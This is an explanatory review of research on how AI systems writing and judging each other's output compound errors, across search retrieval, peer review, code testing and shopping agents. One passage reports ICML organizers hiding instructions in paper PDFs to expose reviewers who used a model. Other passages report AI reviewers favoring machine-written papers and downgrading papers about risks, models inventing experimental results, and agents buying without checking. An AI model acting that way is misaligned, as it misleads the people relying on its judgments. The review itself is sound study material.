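Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers favor machine-written text because the retrievers resemble the models that write it. They also noted that this text has low perplexity, meaning it is easy to predict. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether low perplexity raises relevance scores by varying the rewriting model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Rewrites made at lower temperatures were more predictable, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections.

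All the texts in that test came from the same model, so authorship can't explain the pattern. Changing the temperature could also have changed other features of the writing, although human raters saw little difference in quality.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity statistically, using authorship as an instrument. An instrument is a factor that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome in no other way. With only two kinds of author, the estimate reduces to

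effect of perplexity = (average score of machine text − average score of human text) / (average perplexity of machine text − average perplexity of human text)

Because the numerator is the source bias itself, the method attributes the whole bias to perplexity, whatever caused it. If retrievers ranked passages higher for being shorter or using more specific words, the formula would still produce an effect of perplexity. Even though the method favors finding an effect, only 10 of the 18 estimates were statistically significant. The temperature test is better evidence than these estimates.

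Two studies from 2026 suggest that the bias comes from the training examples instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that the neural retrievers in the original study had all been trained on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and passages labeled as relevant. They compared retrievers before and after this training. Each table cell gives the percentage of queries for which the human original came first, then the percentage for which the machine rewrite did.

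| Retriever and collection | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific abstracts | 27.7 / 22.7 | 24.0 / 31.0 |
| Contriever, Wikipedia | 23.5 / 19.6 | 25.9 / 32.5 |
| E5, scientific abstracts | 5.3 / 20.3 | 9.3 / 13.7 |
| E5, Wikipedia | 33.2 / 19.7 | 11.2 / 13.3 |

Before the training, Contriever favored human text in both collections, while E5 favored human text in one and machine text in the other. Afterward, both models favored machine text in both collections. The last row needs some caution, because the retraining also halved how often E5 found a correct passage.

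Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, though some of the differences were not significant. SimCSE, which had no such training, favored human text on 13 of the 14 datasets. After the researchers trained it on MS MARCO, it favored machine text on 13 and was neutral on the other.

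Retrievers probably prefer machine rewrites because of their training data. The passages labeled relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features will favor machine text even if its training data contained none. The rewrites were often shorter than the originals, but the preference remained when the researchers made them longer, so length alone doesn't explain it.

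Perplexity may still be part of the explanation, since it is one of the features correlated with the labels. But its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million query-document pairs. A correlation that weak could affect which of two nearly identical passages ranks higher, though other features probably matter as well. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the trained retrievers' own encoders, it predicted relevance about as well as chance.

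Source bias isn't inherent to neural retrieval, and a retriever can have it without sharing training text with the model that wrote the page. But many developers use MS MARCO, so separately built search systems could acquire the same bias from it. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training examples that matched the relevant ones in style. They also reduced it in already trained retrievers by removing each vector's component in the direction of the shortcut.

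### Machine-written text in real search results

These experiments tested research models on matched pairs of texts. A live search engine also weighs links, reputation and other signals, and its results depend on which pages are available to rank. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They combined two detectors and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

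*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing between February and August 2025 and examined 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results. It counted a site as machine-written only if most of its text came from a language model, and judged each site on 15 pages because detectors make many mistakes on single pages. By this test, 13.6% of the sites were machine-written. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site.

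The detector wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites from 2014. At that rate, only about 20 of the 2,470 sites it flagged in Bing's results would be human-written. It missed about 2% of machine-written sites made with older models, but it does much worse with newer ones. In September 2026, the researchers made 67 sites with an updated commercial website builder, and the detector missed all of them. The 13.6% is therefore a minimum, and a later count with the same detector could be lower even if machine-written text had spread.

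Machine-written sites had a median rank of 12 in Bing's results, compared with 11 for the others, and both kinds appeared about equally often. These results don't show the preference seen in the laboratory. However, the study included only sites that had reached the top 20, so it can't show whether Bing favored or filtered out machine text before that point. The two groups also differed in content, so if the machine-written pages were less useful, similar ranks could hide a preference for their style.

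AI answer engines search the web, then write an answer and cite their sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four of them 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected 26,266 different sources. They could retrieve the text of 73% of these, and the commercial detector Pangram flagged about 16% of the retrieved texts as AI-generated.

| Answer engine | AI-generated share of cited sources |
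|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos describe the shares for individual engines as fractions of all cited sources, including those they couldn't check, so these figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. It missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, assuming every article was AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated sources that the engines cited, the true overall share would be about 0.16 / 0.69, or 23%.

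Comparing that figure with the 24% for the whole web doesn't show whether answer engines favor machine-written or human-written text. The two studies used different definitions and questions, and the engines often cite government sites and Wikipedia. Testing for a preference would require the pages that each engine considered but didn't cite, which outsiders can't see.

### A feedback loop in numbers

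If rankers do favor machine text, the effect could build on itself. Suppose 10% of the pages on a topic are machine-written. People and models who write new pages read the top search results and copy from them, and the new pages replace the old ones. Each round of this multiplies the odds of machine-written text by 1.5. Odds are the share of machine-written pages divided by the share of human-written ones, so they start at 10/90, or 0.111. After k rounds,

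odds = 0.111 × 1.5ᵏ

share = odds / (1 + odds)

The share rises to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36% and then 46% after five rounds. The result depends heavily on the multiplier:

| Multiplier per round | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 15% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 78% | 99% |

Researchers have found that machine-written text already makes up more than 10% of the whole web. They have measured how much rankers raise the odds that it appears, but only in experiments. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 queries. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, combine these into new articles written to rank well, then added the articles to the pool one at a time. They tested BM25 and a ranker that also used GPT-5-nano. The multipliers here follow from their figures.

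| Machine-written share of pool | Share of BM25's top ten | Multiplier | Share of GPT-5-nano's top ten | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 1.5 | 45% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 68% | 2.1 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 67% | 81% | 2.1 | 80% | 2.0 |

A multiplier of 1.5 is therefore plausible for articles designed to rank well. But these figures don't isolate the effect of machine style on ranking. The writing model was prompted to include important keywords, which would help with any ranker, and BM25 didn't rank machine text higher in the earlier experiments. The new articles also gave the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the Google results, so some of them deserved to rank higher. In Bing's results, where the two kinds of site had similar ranks, the multiplier may be close to 1.

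None of these studies measured how often writers copy from what a ranker shows them. The example also replaces every page in each round, but old pages usually stay online. If writers replaced only a fifth of the pages, the first round would raise the share from 10% to about 11% instead of 14%.

Machine text can also spread without help from rankers, because it is cheap to produce. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Almost four-fifths of the increase since late 2021 came from the least connected sites, which search engines that weigh links would tend to show less often. In a study by He and colleagues, sites in Bing's results that had switched to machine text were adding pages at 2.3 times their earlier rate, while human-written sites had slowed. These patterns look more like the result of cheap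 production than of a loop driven by search rankings.

### Training on what the ranker showed

In the example, the multiplier stays at 1.5, but it could grow if developers retrain the ranker on its own results. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes how this happens in recommendation systems. Users click on and rate the items that a system recommends, and this feedback becomes training data for its next version. Items it never showed get no feedback, so the system has little chance to learn that people would have liked them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a preference for machine text in recommendation systems too.

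Xion and Nejdl tested part of this process by training retrievers on machine-written versions of the relevant passages. The retrievers developed a strong preference for machine text. If retraining of this kind raised the multiplier by 0.1 each round, from 1.5 to 1.9, the share in the example would reach 61% after five rounds instead of 46%. But every training passage in the experiment was machine-written. Real click data would contain a mixture of human and machine text, and the effect of training on a smaller share of machine text is unknown.

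Developers also train language models on web pages, so machine text can influence the models that write later pages. Yu and colleagues note that research on this problem, called model collapse, mostly covers closed loops in which models learn from their own output. The web differs from a closed loop because search engines determine which pages people and answer engines find.

An answer engine can also reuse machine text without new training. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), articles a model had written disproportionately influenced its later answers when it retrieved them. Even one could trigger what the paper calls collapse. It is still unknown whether safeguards would prevent this in a real answer engine.

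### False claims that pass through

When the models that write and rank pages share a preference for machine style, human writers lose readers, but a page that ranks too high can still be accurate. A shared error is more serious because a model can write something false, the ranker can put the page near the top, and the answer engine can repeat the claim.

A neural retriever does little to filter out false claims, because it scores pages by how close they are to the query. If someone asks about drinking alcohol while taking a drug, a page saying it's safe and a page saying it isn't will both score high. Any fact-checking has to come from the re-ranker, signals about the site's reputation, or the model that writes the answer.

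Yu and colleagues tested how well these later stages work. They had a model write new articles and replace facts with plausible but wrong alternatives, then mixed the articles with the Google results. GPT-5-nano also wrote the final answers.

| False-article test | BM25 | GPT-5-nano as ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Altered articles in the top ten, when half the pool was altered | 24% | 0.01% |
| Altered articles in the top ten, when two thirds of the pool was altered | 19% | 0.09% |
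| Answers judged correct, before adding altered articles | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| Answers judged correct, when two thirds of the pool was altered | 65.6% | 67.9% |

BM25 ranked many of the altered articles in the top ten, but they made up at most 0.5% of the sources cited in the answers. GPT-5-nano, the small model that also wrote the answers, ranked almost none of them in the top ten. This is reassuring only if the articles ranked low because of their false facts. They may instead have fit the queries less well, since they began as clickbait written without access to the Google results.

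The larger problem is that the writing model changed facts because the prompt instructed it to, so many of the changes probably conflicted with what it had learned. In a shared blind spot, the writing model treats a false claim as true, and a ranker or answering model with similar training may do the same. Tsui found that models miss errors in their own output but catch the same errors when they come from outside, which suggests that planted errors make the later stages look better than they are.

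The test with the well-written articles comes closer to that situation, because the articles were meant to be accurate. About a third of them still failed to give the right answer. With BM25, machine-written articles supplied 87% of the citations by the end, yet the share of correct answers fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 67.7%. Different answers may still have been wrong, with new errors from the machine-written articles replacing old errors from the Google results. Yu and colleagues did not trace individual errors from article to answer. They also used GPT-5-mini, a larger model from the same family, to decide which answers were correct, and it could have accepted some of the same false claims.

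A more direct experiment would start with questions that a model answers wrongly from memory. The model would write an article answering each question, and researchers would mix these articles with accurate human-written pages. They could then count how often a ranker puts the false article first and how often an answering model repeats its false claim. Comparing models from the same family with models from different families would show how much shared errors contribute to both rates.

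## Papers and code written and reviewed by models

A reviewer's main job is to find mistakes, whereas a search ranker isn't built to check whether a page is true. Scientists and programmers both depend on review. A scientific conference sends each paper to several researchers, who point out flaws and score it. A senior researcher called an area chair then uses their reviews to recommend acceptance or rejection. A software team tests each change to a program and has someone read it before it goes into use. Models now do some of the writing and checking in both fields.

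### How many reviews models write

ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a commercial detector classified 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The figures come from the company that sells the detector.

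When Pangram tested the detector on reviews from 2022, it labeled no human review as fully AI-generated, so it rarely flags people who used no AI. But the test can't measure how well the detector separates reviews that a model wrote from reviews that a person wrote and a model polished, because hardly anyone was doing either in 2022.

That distinction turns out to matter a great deal. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with its own on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

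| | Model wrote it | Model polished it | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's detector | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors found AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but they gave different estimates of how often the model supplied the judgment as well as the wording. Those estimates are the ones that matter for correlated errors, because a reviewer who forms an opinion and has a model tidy the prose still makes their own mistakes.

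ICLR (2026) calls the accuracy of AI-text detectors "far from perfect". The organizers ran two of them on all roughly 76,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews.

The count from ICML, another large machine learning conference, is smaller but firmer. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that some ICML reviewers agreed not to use language models. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 506 of these reviewers, and a person checked every case. The 506 had written 795 reviews with a model's help, about 1% of all reviews at the conference.

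The 1% is a minimum because the method catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer, and people knew about the method for almost the whole review period. The count also excludes reviewers who were allowed to use a model.

AAAI, a general AI conference, commissioned AI reviews itself. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, at less than a dollar per paper. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

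### What an AI reviewer catches

Authors and reviewers at AAAI rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. Among reviewers and area chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. The respondents had volunteered and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

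A survey can't reveal errors that nobody noticed. Biswas and colleagues therefore took papers from the previous year's conference, had a model insert 783 errors one at a time, and counted how many the review system found. They compared the system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

| Type of inserted error | Single prompt | AAAI review system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
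| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation methods | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance compared with earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

The system examines the five areas in separate steps, can run code and search the web, and criticizes its own draft before finishing. It did worst on significance, which was also the most common complaint in the survey's written comments. The significance step found 53% of the errors in that area, but only 45% appeared in the final review, so the system lost some of them when it combined its findings.

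A model inserted these errors, and another model call judged whether each review had found them. This test, like the one with altered articles in search results, therefore provides little evidence about shared blind spots.

### Agreement among AI reviewers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had systems based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

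Good reviewers should agree, so the 0.49 is no cause for concern by itself. To see what the two figures imply together, suppose that every score reflects one underlying quality of the paper plus the reviewer's own independent error. Then

(AI–AI correlation) × (human–human correlation) = (AI–human correlation)²

and the human–human correlation would have to be 0.15² / 0.49, or about 0.05. Human reviewers are inconsistent, but a figure that low would mean their scores were almost unrelated. If they agree more than that, the assumption is wrong, and at least one of the two groups is responding to something the other ignores. The calculation can't show which group is closer to the truth.

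Baumann and colleagues tested how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's final decisions on 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the better human score 82% of the time and the better AI score 71% of the time. But area chairs read these reviews before deciding, and ICLR had told them which ones looked AI-generated. If the chairs gave those reviews less weight, human scores would predict the decisions better even if human scores were no more accurate. The human average also usually draws on more reviews, since only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated.

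*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, using assessments by 45 expert scientists. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had raised, about the same as a second human (25.8%). Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' points resembled nothing in the human reviews. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best-rated human, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported.

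By a different measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore gives an editor a useful extra reader, but adding a second helps less. Many of the shared points may be correct, so to measure shared errors, the experts would have to count how often two AI reviewers make the same incorrect point or miss the same serious flaw.

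Some of the similarity is just habitual phrasing. In Baumann and colleagues' study, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. No phrase was nearly as common in the human reviews.

### When models also write the papers

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how AI reviewers treat papers written by AI. They collected 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, had DeepSeek models write matching papers from the same keywords, and had a DeepSeek model review them all. The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of the matched pairs and lower in 26%. The reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

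To save time and money, the researchers had the writing model predict the results of the experiments in the machine-written papers instead of running them. Human reviewers might not have noticed this from a PDF either, but the 78% still can't be a measure of sound research.

Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had most strongly favored the machine-written paper. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Those percentages would fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgments, a split that could easily arise by chance if people had no preference. People did not share the AI reviewer's strong preference in these pairs, but its worst mistakes would be concentrated there, so estimating how often the two disagree would require a random sample.

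Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemini also favored the machine-written papers, which suggests that the models share a preference for machine-written text rather than each favoring its own output. When a model reworded 40% of the text in human papers without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the 6 needed for acceptance. Machine-written papers scored 0.28 higher than human papers overall, so wording could explain much of the gap.

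The AI reviewer also gave lower scores to human papers that focused on risks, biases or limitations. About 5% of the human papers still fell short after five rounds of revision, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024. If many conferences relied on AI reviewers that scored papers this way, research on such problems would be harder to publish at all of them.

Real conferences look different. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS (a third machine learning conference) and ICML. They counted a text as AI-assisted if they estimated that more than 15% of it came from a model. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

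| | Review without AI assistance | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Paper without AI assistance | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews rated ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Reviewers who avoid extreme scores would produce the same differences without favoring AI-assisted papers. Moving every rating 39% of the way toward 5.76 raises the average for ordinary papers from 5.12 to 5.37 and the average for AI-assisted papers from 4.15 to 4.78. AI-assisted papers gain more in this calculation only because their ratings start lower.

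Sharma and colleagues found that the apparent favoritism of AI-assisted reviews toward AI-assisted papers disappeared once they controlled for paper quality. AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by a model barely distinguished good papers from bad ones.

These findings don't contradict *LLM-REVal*, because models did all the writing and reviewing there, while a person usually took part in both in Sharma and colleagues' data. Even the leniency may depend on which reviews a detector flags. Emi also found higher scores in reviews with more AI text, but *MELD* (2026), which used another detector, found that flagged and unflagged ICLR reviews differed by less than one percentile point in both 2024 and 2025.

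### A conference of AI authors and reviewers

At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. The organizers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, almost the same as in Baumann and colleagues' study, which used reviewing systems from the same researchers.

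The three models differed greatly in how generously they scored. GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favorable ones.

The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 with the AI panel each went to one human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. If Gemini's score was almost always the higher one, as its record suggests, the experts' average can't have been much above 6 − 2.73, or 3.3. That is below the panel's 4.0 cutoff, so the panel was probably too generous to the papers it chose.

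Scores should drop somewhat when people re-examine papers selected for high scores, because luck helps a paper into the top group and doesn't carry over to the next reader. The organizers accepted 48 papers after weighing both kinds of review. No human expert scored the other 174, so we can't tell from the conference how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away.

AI reviewers can also be too harsh. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested the reviewing part of a system that automates research. The reviewer rejected nine of ten papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, yet overlooked flawed experimental results. An organizer can adjust the scores of a reviewer that is consistently harsh or generous, but this won't reveal flaws that the review doesn't mention.

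### One misreading, from specification to review

Software development has a longer chain of checks. Someone writes a specification of what the program should do. A programmer or a model writes the code, then writes tests that run it and compare each result with an expected one. Finally, a reviewer reads the change.

Suppose an online shop's specification says that orders of 50 euros or more ship free and smaller ones cost 5 euros to ship. A model misreads "50 or more" as "more than 50" and writes this function with three tests:

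```
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

assert shipping(40) == 5
assert shipping(60) == 0
assert shipping(50) == 5
```

All three tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly 50 euros pays for shipping that should be free. The third test covers this case, but its expected result is wrong.

The usual measures of test quality would not expose the problem. The tests cover every line of the function. Mutation testing makes small changes to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail. One standard change, replacing > with >=, happens to correct the program, but the third test would then fail and the tool would record that the tests had caught a fault.

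The reviewing model sees code and tests that agree. If it compares them only with each other, or misreads the specification in the same way as the model that wrote them, it will approve the change. If a programmer later corrects the function, the test will fail, and the correction will look like the mistake.

A test's oracle is the source of its expected result. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined tests for 24 Java repositories and found that models mostly wrote oracles that matched what the code did rather than what it was supposed to do. Those oracles still had more potential to detect faults than those from EvoSuite, an older tool that records the code's current behavior.

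*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes a follow-up study. When models generated tests from faulty code, the tests inherited its faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. Out of 100 faults, about 86 would then reach the reviewer with passing tests, instead of 75. Researchers often judge test-writing systems by whether the tests pass and cover the changed code, so a test that inherits a fault can still count as a success.

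One precaution is to hide the code from the model that writes the expected results. In its experiments, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) kept only the inputs of each test and had a model work out the expected result from the written description. This prevents the model from copying the code's behavior, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the description in the same way twice, as could happen with a phrase like "50 or more".

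### Reviewing one's own work

A programmer might expect a model to catch its own mistake on a second look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In the simplest case, the planted error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The size of the blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's answer) / (success rate when it is in the user's message)

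where success means that the model still reaches the correct final answer. At Tsui's average of 64.5%, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages would recover from only 28 of the same errors in its own answers.

The 14 models in the test were able to correct the errors they missed. Tsui traces this failure to post-training data, which mostly shows polished answers and rarely shows anyone noticing a mistake and fixing it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples, most containing corrections, reduced it by 76.0% in one model. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, had little or no blind spot. One of them recovered from 92% of the errors in its own answers to school math problems and 89% of those in the user's message.

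A model may not review its own work well even in a new session, where the draft looks like someone else's. In Tsui's tests on natural errors, models were shown mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected, now presented as coming from the user, and caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a method based on reviewing in a new session, but it does not measure the blind spot directly.

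A new session would therefore catch perhaps one in ten of the missed mistakes. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, wherever the mistakes appeared. These errors were in math and factual answers, and the rate could differ for code. But the gap between planted and natural errors is a strong reason not to treat a second session with the same model as an independent reviewer.

Even so, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that AI code reviews on GitHub usually come from the same product that wrote the change. A model from another company may catch bugs that the first one misses, because the errors of different companies' models are far from identical. None of these studies measures how much switching models would help with code. A direct test would collect bugs that one model had written and then missed in review, confirm them with tests written by people, and compare how many the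 same model and another company's model each found in a new session.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

Programmers have an advantage over scientists because they can run the code. A crash or a wrong total is evidence of an error that doesn't depend on the models' judgment, however many of them approved the change. Some parts of a scientific paper allow similar checks, but each kind of check misses some errors.

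| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests with expected results from people | The code gives those results | Cases that nobody tested |
| Formal proof | The code meets a precise specification for every input | Mistakes in that specification |
| Looking up references | The cited works exist | Whether they support the claim |
| Rerunning a paper's experiments | The reported results can be reproduced | Whether the experiments answer the question |

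In the shipping example, a formal proof would succeed if a model had translated the specification as "total > 50", because the code does the same. Comparing two separately written versions would reveal the error only if one of them was right about 50 euros, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs fail together more often than expected. The most reliable remedy, which also takes the least work, is for the shop's owner to write down that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free before any model writes code. A test based on that example will fail on the faulty code.

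The most widely used conference check on papers is whether their references exist. At Agents4Science, an automated web search found no problem in 111 of the 253 papers and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. A flagged reference can still be real, since ICLR's similar tool also flagged real papers whose titles had been translated into English by the authors citing them. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged ICLR submission before the organizers rejected any for invented references.

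A paper can pass this check without containing any real research. Li and colleagues' system removed references that it couldn't verify, so its papers could have reported invented results while citing only verified sources. Asking for the code and raw output would have exposed the invented results. Reviewers can do this for much of machine learning, but they can't repeat a five-year medical trial.

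Even a successful rerun doesn't show whether the work is new and important. A search can find an earlier paper with the same idea, but finding nothing doesn't prove that no such paper exists. The importance of a result may not be clear for years, so reviewers have no established answer to check their judgment against. The AAAI system was also weakest at judging novelty and importance, so this is the part of a review where human judgment is hardest to replace.

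## AI agents that buy, sell and set prices in the same market

A shopping agent, a language model that can search stores and pay for things, can complete a bad purchase before anyone looks at it, whereas a person can still overrule a model that reviews a paper or a code change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. On the selling side, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

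### From listing to payment

For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Similar agents could make the same errors at any step of the purchase.

| Step | What happens | What similar agents could all get wrong |
|---|---|---|
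| Listing | Each business registers a name and description | Believing the same false claim |
| Search | The customer's agent writes a query and gets a list of businesses | Writing a query that misses the same good restaurants |
| Comparison | The customer's agent asks some of them about prices and seating | Contacting the same few businesses |
| Negotiation | The businesses' agents send offers | Accepting an early offer without waiting for a better one |
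| Payment | The customer's agent pays for one offer | Paying without checking that the restaurant has outdoor seating |

### When every buyer makes the same mistake

Suppose 100 people ask their agents about a space heater that is a bad buy, and each agent misjudges such products 10% of the time. If the agents err independently, about ten people buy the heater. If all 100 agents share one model and always reach the same verdict, there is a 10% chance that all 100 people buy it and a 90% chance that nobody does.

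| | Independent agents | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad purchases | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody buys the heater | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that more than 20 people do | 0.08% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 do | Practically zero | 10% |

Each buyer's risk is 10% in both cases, and the average loss is the same if the cost of a mistake doesn't depend on how many buyers make it. But suppose the seller can afford to refund only 30 buyers. Everyone who wants a refund will almost certainly get one if the agents err independently. If they share a verdict, there is a one in ten chance that all 100 buyers will want refunds and 70 won't get them, so an average of seven buyers go without.

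Most real cases would fall between full independence and full agreement, because even one model doesn't always give the same answer. The standard deviation of the number of bad purchases is 3 if the agents are independent, 30 if they always agree, and already about 17 at a correlation of 0.3.

### What makes agents choose the same product

Allouah and colleagues measured how often agents make the same choice. They built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows of four, with details based on real Amazon listings. The agent sees a screenshot and must pick a good product for a buyer with no particular requirements. The study covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

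Some tests had a correct answer. When eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9.3% of the time, Gemini 1.0% and Claude 0.5%. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 points higher, Claude missed it 28.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 15.1% and Gemini never. The models have different weaknesses, so these mistakes should cause less crowding in a market with a mixture of models.

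The researchers then shuffled the products 500 times per category and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They used the agents' choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. The next table shows how often, based on these estimates, each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. Without position bias, each position would be chosen 12.5% of the time.

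| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first from left | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, second | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, third | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, fourth | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Whole bottom row | 22.7% | 26.0% | 41.5% |

All three models favor the top row but prefer different places in it. Two agents choosing from this page would pick the same product 21% of the time if both used GPT-4.1, 18% if both used Claude and 14% if both used Gemini. If they used different models, they would pick the same product between 13.0% and 13.6% of the time, barely above chance. Having buyers use different models therefore removes most of the crowding caused by position on this page.

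It might help less when agents read a plain list of products instead of a page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with such lists. Claude and GPT-4.1 favored the first item, while Gemini favored the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference in either format.

The models also shared some preferences. This is what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

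| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Trusting a badge or a rating can be sensible, but if a store gives its badge to a bad product, or a seller buys fake reviews, agents built by different companies will all be drawn to that product. The error comes from information the agents share, so changing models won't fix it.

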